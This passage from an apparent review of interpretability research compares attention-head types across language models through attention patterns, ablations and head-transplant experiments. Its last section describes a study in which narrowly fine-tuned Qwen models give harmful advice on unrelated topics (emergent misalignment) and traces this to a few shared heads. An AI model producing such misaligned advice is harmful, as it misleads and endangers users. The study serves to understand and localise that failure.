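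The researchers broke down the head's attention score and output into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's activations with an identifiable meaning. The largest contribution to the attention score paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest contribution to the output turned "the current token is a line break" into "predict a line break", as in a literal induction head. So the head uses a different rule from a literal induction head to decide where to attend, but copies what it finds in the same way.

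Two heads with the same copying rule can have different effects on the same prompt. With no earlier "gleam" to match, a literal induction head would probably contribute little at this point, and its effect vector would be very different from the rhyme head's. If both lines ended in "dream", both heads could attend to the first line break and promote another line break. Comparing effect vectors on the rhyming lines alone would miss this similarity, but a researcher could find it by comparing the heads' OV circuits or by choosing prompts on which both heads have something to copy.

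HeadVis revealed other heads that match by looser rules, such as matching words across languages or "aunt" with "uncle". Another head, which earlier work had identified as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, also copies whatever content it attends to. Its attention depends on whether the model has marked something earlier in the text as relevant, such as an answer option or a speaker in a dialogue. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions.

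In GPT-2 small's name circuit, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the word after it. The two groups' attention patterns at that position barely overlap, but Nainani and colleagues describe them as serving similar functions because both groups signal to later heads that "John" has already appeared.

### One head with several behaviours

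Anthropic also found an early-layer head with three apparently unrelated behaviours:

- It attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model keep track of line width.
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".
- It attends between the two parts of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

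To check whether the three behaviours were separate, the researchers reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to their main axes of variation. The behaviours formed distinct clusters in each. The researchers treat this result as a source of hypotheses, since a behaviour can look separate on those axes without the difference affecting the attention score.

How similar this head looks to another one depends on the prompts. Suppose a head in a second model only links the pieces of words. On prose with no dates or line breaks, the two heads might match almost perfectly. On a poem or a list of historical events, they would look very different. Averaging over mixed prompts would give an intermediate score that depends on how many poems the researcher included. The examples also didn't show the limits of the head's behaviour with years. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt,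 the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Knowing which token a head attends to may not reveal what it reads there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a mid-layer head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The head was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written to that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. A head in another model could attend just as strongly to "a" because it is an article.

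### Xu's ablation test

The studies so far started with heads already linked to some task. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, asked whether attention statistics can find groups of heads that matter without a task in mind, and used ablation to check. The procedure, which Xu calls a closure test, works as follows:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts. For each text, record each head's largest attention weight at a chosen position. A high value means that the head focuses on some token, whichever one it is.
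2. Mark each head as focused or unfocused on each text, using its own median as the dividing line. Every head is then focused on half the texts.
3. Estimate how well each head's state predicts every other head's state once the remaining heads are taken into account. Group the heads with the strongest links.
4. Choose one group as the candidate, favouring groups that are well separated from the rest and whose heads attend to the same kind of token.
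5. Set the outputs of the candidate heads to zero and run the texts again. Record the change $\Delta$ in the loss (the penalty for poor predictions), in accuracy, and in the logit of the correct token.
6. Do the same for five random sets with the same number of heads, and compute

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{candidate}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

A group passes if removing it makes predictions worse on all three measures and clearly worse than the random removals on at least one.

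Xu ran the test four times on two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, in which every token passes through the whole network. A fifth test used OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. The synthetic texts contain repeated sequences of the kind that induction heads complete.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, correct logit |
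|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | +2.0 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural (637 texts) | 22 | −0.65 | −5.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 |

All four groups from the dense models passed, though Xu calls the second a weak pass. The OLMoE group failed because removing it improved the loss.

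OLMoE's group of heads failed even though the statistics behind it looked sound. Ordinary clustering of the model's heads on natural text had found nothing that matched their known attention types. Xu then sorted the texts by which subnetworks they used, and one set of 637 texts gave a clear signal, stronger than any from ten random divisions of the texts. But removing the 22 heads this identified lowered the loss on those texts, and lowered it even more on the others. Xu interprets this to mean that the heads mostly add noise.

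The passes need qualification. With only five random sets, a rank comparison cannot give a p-value below 1/6, and the very large z-scores depend on a standard deviation estimated from five numbers. In the OLMo test on natural text, the random removals all had nearly the same small effect, which inflated z to 36. The candidate group in that test also came entirely from the first two layers. Xu restricted the random sets to the candidate's layers in the synthetic tests, but the general protocol draws them from the whole model, so depth could explain part of the difference on natural text.

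Another problem with the synthetic tests is that OLMo got only 1% of the texts right even before Xu removed anything, so it is hard to say which ability the heads were supporting.

Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, but that logit is hard to interpret without the others. In Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.0 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the other logits must have fallen too. Xu attributes the small change in loss to self-repair by later layers. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that the group matters.

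Xu lists further limits. Zero ablation is a harsh intervention, and a milder one might reverse the contrast between dense and mixture-of-experts models. The study included only one mixture-of-experts model, and both dense models have about a billion parameters.

Xu grouped heads that focus sharply on the same texts, but those heads may have quite different attention patterns. This is the biggest limit on using the results to judge whether similar attention means similar effects. A head that attends to the first token and one that attends to the preceding token could belong to the same group if both tend to sharpen on the same texts. The test also measures the damage from removing the whole group, so it can't show whether the group's members promote the same tokens. The results support ablating any group of heads found by attention statistics before calling it a circuit, but they don't show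 how often heads with matching patterns have matching effects.

### When the pattern forms and when the head starts to matter

Xu also ablated heads at saved training checkpoints, which bears more directly on attention patterns. Xu classified heads by where they attend at the end of training, then measured their selectivity and the effect of removing them at earlier checkpoints. Selectivity is the heads' attention to their characteristic target divided by their attention to a random position, and Xu treats 30 as the threshold for a formed pattern. The effect of removal is given as a z-score, where a positive z for loss and a negative z for accuracy indicate harm.

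| Model and training step | Type of head | Selectivity | z, loss | z, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, step 512 | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | First-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| Pythia 1B, step 3,000 | First-token | 8.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMoE, step 100,000 | First-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, step 200,000 | First-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

At step 512, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them improved the loss. At step 1,000, the OLMo heads that later became first-token heads paid less attention to the first token than to a random one, yet removing them reduced accuracy. In OLMoE, selectivity grew sixfold between steps 100,000 and 200,000, but the damage from removal barely changed.

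The OLMo heads may have been doing a different job at step 1,000 from the one they had at the end of training. Ablation shows that something depended on them at that step, but we can't tell what from their later label. The evidence that they mattered also rests on accuracy alone, since the loss barely changed. The Pythia result is easier to interpret, because a sharp attention pattern there clearly came without a useful effect. When researchers compare models at different stages of training, previous-token heads from an early checkpoint could match those of a finished model in attention while contributing nothing useful to the output.

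Attention and effect can also develop together. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models as they learned the task with John and Mary. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, John. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing. 21 of its 144 heads contributed to this by writing the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information that these heads read at the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, which shows that they were copying the name they read there.

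In the finished model, another head lowers the repeated name's logit. At training step 2,000, that head put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention of "John" and had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. Both grew while the model's accuracy recovered.

These results may differ from Xu's partly because the two studies measured different things. Dahiya and Blondin chose one head for its effect in the finished model and tracked its direct contribution to one name, on prompts built for this. Xu chose groups of heads for their final attention patterns and measured how well the model predicted the next token overall. A group can develop its final attention pattern, or start to matter for prediction, for reasons unrelated to the job it is named for. Tracking a specific token on a specific task makes it easier to tell whether the attention and the effect belong to the same behaviour.

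## Head types that recur across models

Researchers have reported several types of attention head that recur across language models, with similar attention patterns and similar effects on the output. If a type behaved the same way in every model, its label in one model would be a good guide to the next. The strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers found the heads. If they searched by attention pattern, they still have to measure the effect in each model, and if they searched by effect, they still have to compare the attention patterns.

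### Induction heads

Induction heads have the strongest evidence because their definition includes both attention and effect. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for them with sequences of random tokens that repeat, so that a model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first. They gave each head two scores. Prefix matching is the average share of attention that the head gives, from each position in the repeat, to the token that came next last time:

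$$\text{prefix matching}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} A_{i,\,j(i)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of positions in the repeat, and $j(i)$ is the position just after the earlier occurrence of token $i$. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the attended token, and is negative if the head lowers that logit. An induction head has high values for both scores.

The study covered 34 transformers, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Every ordinary model with at least two layers developed induction heads. Heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the link was stronger among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Attention was therefore a fair guide to effect, though an imperfect one, as three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model show:

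| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends from a word in a German sentence to the matching next word in the English and French versions. It matches prefixes better than the literal copying head but copies far less. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further. If so, a score based on the head's own output would understate its effect.

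In the models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, and listed them among their unexplained findings. These heads may be related to the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. Matching heads by their attention on repeated text would group them with induction heads, even though they have the opposite effect on the prediction.

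Total effects are known only for the small models, because the computation needed to ablate every head grows faster than the size of the model. The researchers set one head's output to zero at a time, held all the attention patterns at their original values, and recorded the change in loss on 10,000 tokens. In models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The researchers call the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive. In a 6-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed this improvement in the opposite direction from removing the others.

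Induction heads form at different relative depths in models of different sizes. They form in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of 5- and 6-layer models with MLPs. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most form in the first half of the layers. Searching only at the same relative depth is therefore risky for models of different sizes, as noted earlier for models of different design.

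The mechanism behind the attention pattern can differ too. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, an earlier head copies information about each token into the next token's position, and the induction head attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one. They also saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position. The induction head then attends to the position after that occurrence. Both mechanisms produce the same attention pattern and the same copying, but disabling the heads that copy the previous token would break only the first mechanism.

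The 34 models provide limited evidence of universality because Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. Outside replications add some evidence. Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found probable induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards. At Redwood Research, Adam Scherlis and colleagues found them reliably in two-layer models. They also replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss that ablating the head would cause, and allowing two-token matches recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so came from attention that the standard description of induction heads leaves out.

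Anthropic later computed a version of the prefix-matching score on ordinary text for the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Early-layer induction heads mostly copied literally, while heads in the middle layers matched more loosely, like the rhyme head described earlier. The score counts only exact token matches, so it misses loose ones. A survey that uses it and finds fewer induction heads in a larger model could be finding only that fewer heads copy literally.

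### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found a type by what it writes. These heads move a token one step along a sequence, from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "1" to "2". The test uses only weights:

1. Take a token from one of eight ordered lists, including the numbers up to 200, days, months and letters.
2. Pass its embedding through the first MLP, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. This is the same matrix product that revealed copy suppression, and it gives the logits the head would add if it attended only to that token.
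3. Count a success if the next item in the list gets a higher logit than every other item in the list.
4. Divide the successes by the number of tokens tested. A head with a score above one half is a successor head.

Researchers have found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, but not in GPT-2 Large. Pythia-1.4B has only one, head 0 of layer 12. Its score is eight times the next highest, which is therefore at most 0.125 because no score can exceed 1.

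The test compares the successor only with the other items in its list. A head that lowered the logit of every day of the week, but lowered "Tuesday" the least, would pass the test for "Monday". The test also leaves out the QK circuit, so a head could pass without ever attending to a day or a number in real text.

Gould and colleagues examined where a successor head attends in only one model, Pythia-1.4B, so it is unknown whether the successor heads of different models attend alike. Using 128 passages of the model's training data, they replaced the head's direct effect with its average and found the places where this made predictions worse. About 38% of the resulting increase in loss came from cases where the head attended strongly to an item in a list and the correct next token was its successor. The rest included acronyms, where the head might attend to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD",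 and cases where the next token was a larger number. When the researchers let later layers respond to the replacement, the share for succession was 27%.

On each of 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, removing this head reduced the correct token's logit more than removing any other head did. This is good evidence that the head has a real effect in Pythia-1.4B. For the other models, the evidence that the heads increment anything comes from their weights.

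Some evidence suggests that successor heads in different models share a mechanism. The researchers broke down the head's input into features, using as few as possible to explain each input. For numbers up to 99, the most important feature was often the same for all numbers with the same last digit. This pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium that another group had trained. The researchers also scored successor heads on Roman numerals, which they had left out of the original lists. The Pythia models scored high but the original Llama-7B scored poorly, so successor heads in different models agree better on the lists used to find them than on a new one.

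### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head finds a relevant passage in a long text and brings its content to the end of the prompt. Researchers apply the name to heads that pass different tests. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* that the original definition relied on copy-and-paste behaviour when a model had to find a sentence hidden in a long document. They instead rank heads by attention in relation to the question, and call theirs query-focused retrieval heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses only a head's output. A head counts as a retrieval head for a given prompt if the correct answer is among the ten tokens it most promotes, and for a style of prompt if this happens on at least 10% of prompts in that style.

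Which heads are assigned to a type depends on the test used. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two detectors and found that they picked only partly overlapping sets of heads, although the estimated effect of the heads had the same sign under both. It found 51 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 5% of the model's 1,024 heads, but the counts changed with the length of the text and the cutoff. If two studies report different numbers of retrieval heads in two models, the difference may therefore come from the detection method.

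The most direct comparison between models is in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involve extracting facts from companies' annual reports. For each task and model, they ranked the query-focused retrieval heads, ablated the highest-ranked ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. This gives a grid for each model, and the grids of two models can be compared in two ways. In an invented example with three tasks, each cell gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for model X and then for model Y.

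| Heads chosen for | Revenue task | Name task | Date task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20, 5 | 10, 5 | 60, 35 | 30, 15 |
| Names | 10, 5 | 0, 0 | 20, 40 | 10, 15 |
| Dates | 15, 20 | 5, 10 | 40, 60 | 20, 30 |
| Average | 15, 10 | 5, 5 | 40, 45 | 20, 20 |

The right-hand column shows the average damage each group of heads does, and the correlation between the two models' averages is zero. The revenue heads do the most damage in X, but in Y they do no more than the name heads. The bottom row shows how fragile each task is, and the results are very similar in both models, with the date task suffering most and the name task least.

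The real results followed the same pattern but were less extreme. After Anand and colleagues controlled for the number of heads removed, the damage from removing a task's head group in one model explained little of the variation in another ($R^2$ = 0.02–0.15, or correlations of at most 0.39). Task fragility agreed better across models ($R^2$ = 0.18–0.59, or correlations of 0.42 to 0.77).

Both ranges are hard to interpret with so few tasks. If each comparison uses eight points, two unrelated sets of numbers would have an average $R^2$ of 1/7, or 0.14, and the agreement between head groups would be no better than chance. With eight points, an $R^2$ needs to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the lower figures for fragility would not be convincing either. Three models also give only three pairs to compare.

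Even if the models firmly agreed on which tasks were fragile, that wouldn't show that their heads correspond. Some facts may be harder to find in an annual report, for instance because it contains many similar numbers, and any model that loses part of its retrieval ability would fail on them first. Within each model, restoring the heads' original outputs recovered a substantial or nearly full share of the answer's lost log-probability, while restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not. So a type of head identified by attention had a causal effect in all three models, but the heads that mattered for a given task in one model were a poor guide to those that mattered in another.

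Models also differ in how many retrieval heads they have, so removing the same number from each would be an unfair comparison. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which studies six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, instead removes the highest-ranked heads until each model has lost a set amount, such as 0.86 logits. It scales down the last head if removing it completely would overshoot. Researchers could then compare how models respond to equal damage. Strong retrieval heads are rare in both the smallest and largest models. Only one head in the smallest and two in the largest scored at least 0.5, although the study counts any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

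*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies heads that help a model recognise the task from examples in the prompt. It selects the top 3% of these heads using SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, and removes them on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to near zero on three of those datasets, including MR, which also consists of film reviews. Two Qwen models showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Yi-34B, accuracy fell much less on MR and instead dropped on a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The same selection procedure produced heads with different effects in different models.

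Models agree better on the layers where a type of head appears. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, the pointer heads, which attend to the right image, sit in the same middle layers of all four vision-language models, drawn from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families. The paper suggests that a role recurring in independently trained models more plausibly comes from architecture and multi-image training than from a quirk of one model. However, InternVL3.5 models of this size also start from a Qwen3 language model, so both families may have inherited the arrangement from Qwen3.

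Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 18 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 retrieval tasks. Each prompt contained a context, such as a story, and a request, such as "What is the city of the story?" They ran a model on two prompts and copied the residual stream at the last position, in a middle layer, from the first run into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, it kept at least 70% of the probability it normally gave to the correct answer. Middle layers therefore represent the request, and later layers find the answer in the context, in a wide range of models. The study examined individual heads only in Pythia-2.8B, so the computation could be distributed differently across heads in each of the other 17 models.

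### Heads that compare numbers

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* is unusual in measuring an effect for every head in every model. It gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and paired each prompt with a version in which the numbers were swapped. It then patched the output of one head at a time, at the last position, from a run where the answer was "Yes" into a run where it was "No". A score of 1 means that the patch completely restored the difference between the two logits. The three highest-scoring heads in each model were:

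| Model | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The first section contrasted localised heads in Qwen models with a more distributed computation elsewhere. That contrast is clear for Gemma, but Llama's top head scores more than twice as high as the next, a larger gap than in Qwen2.5-7B. The better evidence that Llama differs comes from the residual stream before the top head runs. In the Qwen models, the researchers could separate true comparisons from false ones only after the layer containing the top heads. In Llama they could do so two layers earlier, which suggests that the top head passes on an answer that other components have already computed. Patching alone would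 have given the Llama head the same label as the Qwen heads.

Even within the Qwen family, some heads are more alike than others. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, one earlier head feeds both of the main ones, and patching that connection restores between 0.10 and 0.25 of the logit difference. Patching the strongest connection in Qwen3-4B restores only 0.02. The study shows that the Qwen heads share an effect, but it didn't compare their attention patterns.

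### Classifying heads from their weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extend the weight-based approach to 20 relations, such as country to capital or adjective to comparative. Their method, MAPS, computes for each source token $s$ the list $m_s$ of logits that a head would add if it attended only to that token. The score for a relation $R$ is the share of known pairs in which the target $t$ is near the top of that list:

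$$\phi_R(h) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

$D_R$ is the set of pairs, and $k$ is 10 for most relations, or 25 in Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15%. In GPT-2, with 43 country–capital pairs, a head must have the right capital in its top 10 for at least seven countries. The table gives the number of such heads in six models for five of the relations.

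| Model | All heads | Name copying | Country to capital | Adjective to comparative | Word to first letter | Word to homophone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 1,200 | 71 | 60 | 45 | 4 | 0 |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | 25 | 17 | 47 | 5 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 27 | 26 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 23 | 31 | 28 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 14 | 26 | 25 | 19 | 2 |

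Most of these functions recur in all six models, but the number of heads involved varies widely. About 5% of the heads in GPT-2 xl map countries to capitals, compared with 0.5% in each Llama model. Elhelo and Geva argue that models encode relations to a similar degree, since the highest score for each relation is similar across models. This holds better for name copying than for country to capital. The best name-copying head scored 0.65 in Pythia 12B, 0.71 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.83 in Llama-3.1 70B, while the best country-to-capital heads in the same three models scored 0.97, 0.49 and 0.87.

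The researchers checked the scores against the heads' behaviour on real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's weight-based score and the tokens it promoted was above 0.7 for most relations. It was only 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter when the head could attend to the whole prompt.

They also removed the highest-scoring heads in five of the six models. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on country-to-capital questions from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks barely changed. The effect was less specific for comparatives, where accuracy on control tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both the drops from removing random heads and the drops on control tasks. Because these tests could remove up to 150 heads,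 or 250 in the largest model, they are better evidence for what the groups do than for each head's label.

Because MAPS ignores the QK circuit, it cannot distinguish an induction head from a head that copies whatever name it sees. In GPT-2 small, it correctly identified the known name movers and the heads that suppress names. It also found 25 other heads with similar operations that earlier studies of the circuit had not reported. Those heads may serve other tasks, or they may rarely attend to a name. The method also can't represent operations that involve positions or multi-token phrases. It finds fewer functions in early layers, where heads may write information for later layers rather than for the output. Heads are easiest to match by attention in those early layers, so the two methods work best in different parts of the model.

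### How much of a model the types cover

Researchers looked for the head types in this section, usually because the behaviour was easy to describe. This limits what their recurrence can prove. A researcher who has described a head in one model can search every head of the next model for the closest match, and will report the type as recurring if a single head passes the test for that type. If 0.4% of heads passed by chance, a model with 1,200 heads would have a better than 99% chance of containing at least one that did.

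Elhelo and Geva showed that this can happen by applying their method, as a control, to random matrices with the same average and spread as the real weights. Five of these matrices passed for GPT-2 xl, and none passed for the other five models. The trained GPT-2 xl has 250 passing heads, clearly more than chance would produce, but a single passing head there would have been weak evidence.

For each type, the table lists how the researchers identified it, where they intervened to measure its effect, and how many heads it includes in one model.

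| Type | Identified by | Models | Effect of intervening measured in | Heads covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Attention and direct effect | Olsson and colleagues' models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo | Small models | Varies with cutoff |
| Successor | Weights | Pythia, GPT-2, Llama-2 | Pythia-1.4B | 1 of 384 (Pythia-1.4B) |
| Retrieval | Attention, output or both | Many, including Llama-3.1-8B | All three models of Anand and colleagues | 51 of 1,024 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
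| Number comparison | Effect | Six models | All six | 1 or 2 in each Qwen model |
| Twenty relations | Weights | Six models | Five models | 250 of 1,200 (GPT-2 xl) |

Even the broadest set of types, the 20 relations, covers only 21% of the heads in GPT-2 xl. The percentages can't be added because one head can have several functions. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the classified heads implement relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in each of the two Llama models.

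Elhelo and Geva also tried to describe heads without choosing the functions in advance. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they found the 30 tokens that its OV circuit amplifies most, listed the five tokens it maps each one to, and asked GPT-4o to identify a pattern. GPT-4o found one for 62% of the heads. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

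This is much better coverage, but a description such as "maps a day to a month and a month to a year" shows only that a head's weights are interpretable. It doesn't show whether another model has a head with the same function, and the researchers did not match the descriptions across the two models. The descriptions also don't cover where the heads attend or what happens when they are removed.

A label can also be correct for the prompts that produced it and still cover only part of what the head does. Anthropic studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seemed to attend to the odd one out. In 185 constructed sentences stating that five cities were all in one country, when one was not, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The head's weights supported this explanation, since its query for a country pointed away from its keys for cities in that country (average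 cosine similarity −0.47) and was neutral towards cities elsewhere. But in ordinary text, many of the examples with the strongest attention did not clearly fit, and some had nothing to do with places. Searching a second model with only the constructed sentences might therefore turn up a head that scored just as well, without showing whether the rest of its behaviour matched.

One way to reduce these problems is to choose heads at random from one model, measure their attention and effects on ordinary text, and then search for counterparts in another model. The result would include heads with no counterpart, which a search for known types leaves out. The joint test described earlier does this for every head at once.

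## Exchanging heads between models

The most direct way to test whether two heads are interchangeable is to exchange them. A researcher takes something from a head in one model, the donor, and puts it in place of the same thing in another model, the receiver. If the receiver behaves as before, the donor's part was a good substitute. This is activation patching between two models instead of two prompts. There are three things to move, and each leaves the receiver with a different amount of work:

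| What moves | What the receiver still does for that head |
|---|---|
| Output | Nothing |
| Attention pattern | Reads its own residual stream and writes with its own OV circuit |
| Weights | Runs the donor's head on its own residual stream |

A transplanted output also reflects the donor's earlier layers, because those layers supplied the head's input. Transplanted weights instead operate on whatever input the receiver's earlier layers provide.

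### The recovery ratio

Let $S$ be a score for the behaviour, such as Mary's logit minus John's. The researcher runs the receiver three times: intact ($S_{\text{own}}$), with its head removed or reset to some baseline ($S_{\text{removed}}$), and with the donor's version in the head's place ($S_{\text{donor}}$). The recovery ratio is the effect that the donor restores, divided by the effect of the receiver's own head:

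$$R = \frac{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{removed}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{removed}}}$$

In an invented example, the margin between the names is 3.0 in the intact model, 1.0 without the head and 2.5 with the donor's head in its place. The donor's head restores 1.5 of the 2.0 lost, so the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the donor's head does as much as the original, and 0 means it does no better than removing the head. If the donor's head suppressed Mary and lowered the margin to 0.2, the ratio would be −0.4.

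The ratio becomes unreliable when the receiver's own head has very little effect. If the margin is 1.05 with the head and 1.00 without it, a donor that brings it to 1.10 scores 2.0, though these differences are too small to matter. The ratio also measures only the margin between Mary and John, so a donor could restore that margin while making "store" far more likely than either name. Comparing effect vectors would reveal this.

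A high ratio also doesn't establish that two heads play the same role in a circuit. Heads P and Q from the first section add the same amount to Mary's logit on the original sentence, so exchanging their outputs there would give a ratio of 1. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly argues that when a patch between prompts in one model changes log-probabilities but not the model's preferred answer, it has affected the model without necessarily transferring a computation.

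### Moving outputs between three fine-tunes

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, exchanged head outputs between three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment.

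To find the heads responsible, they computed the average difference in the residual stream between misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched each of the 368 heads in the first 23 layers from a fine-tune into the original model and ranked the heads by how far each one moved the residual stream in that direction. Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three random lists of five would almost never have even one head in common. The fine-tunes all started from the same weights, though, so each may have adjusted heads that were already suited to producing this behaviour.

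Before the exchange, Haseeb and Tahir checked that the heads matter. While each fine-tune wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the original Qwen model. They compared this with replacing ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
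|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified fine-tune | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The exchange itself used the three shared heads and nine test prompts. Each prompt came with one fixed aligned response and one fixed misaligned response, and the score was how much more likely the model found the misaligned one, per token. The baseline was again the original Qwen model's outputs. The average recovery ratios were:

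| Donor | Into medical | Into finance | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 1.10 | – | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | – |

Every transfer moved the score in the same direction as the receiver's own heads did, on every prompt Haseeb and Tahir counted. They left out one prompt for the finance model because its own heads had almost no effect there. The averages are rough because there were so few prompts. The 95% interval for sports into medical runs from 0.78 to 1.67, and only the interval for medical into finance excludes 1.

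The highest figure, 1.19 for sports heads in the medical model, is partly an artefact of averaging ratios. On one prompt, the medical model's own heads changed the score by only about 0.02, and dividing by that small change gave the sports donor a ratio of 2.73. Dividing the average effects instead lowers the 1.19 to about 0.96, and the six results then range from about 0.58 to 1.09.

Haseeb and Tahir used random heads as a control for the replacement test but not for the exchange. Random heads would have been a poor control there, since a head with almost no effect gives an unstable ratio. A donor trained on harmless advice would have been more useful. They had one, fine-tuned on benign medical advice, but used it only in the replacement test. If its outputs had restored as much of the score, the shared heads might carry something that any fine-tuning on advice produces.

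The researchers also note that all the fixed responses came from the medical fine-tune, which may favour that model. They add that the exchange transferred the heads' outputs, so the donor's heads may have produced the right outputs only because the donor's earlier layers had changed.

### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

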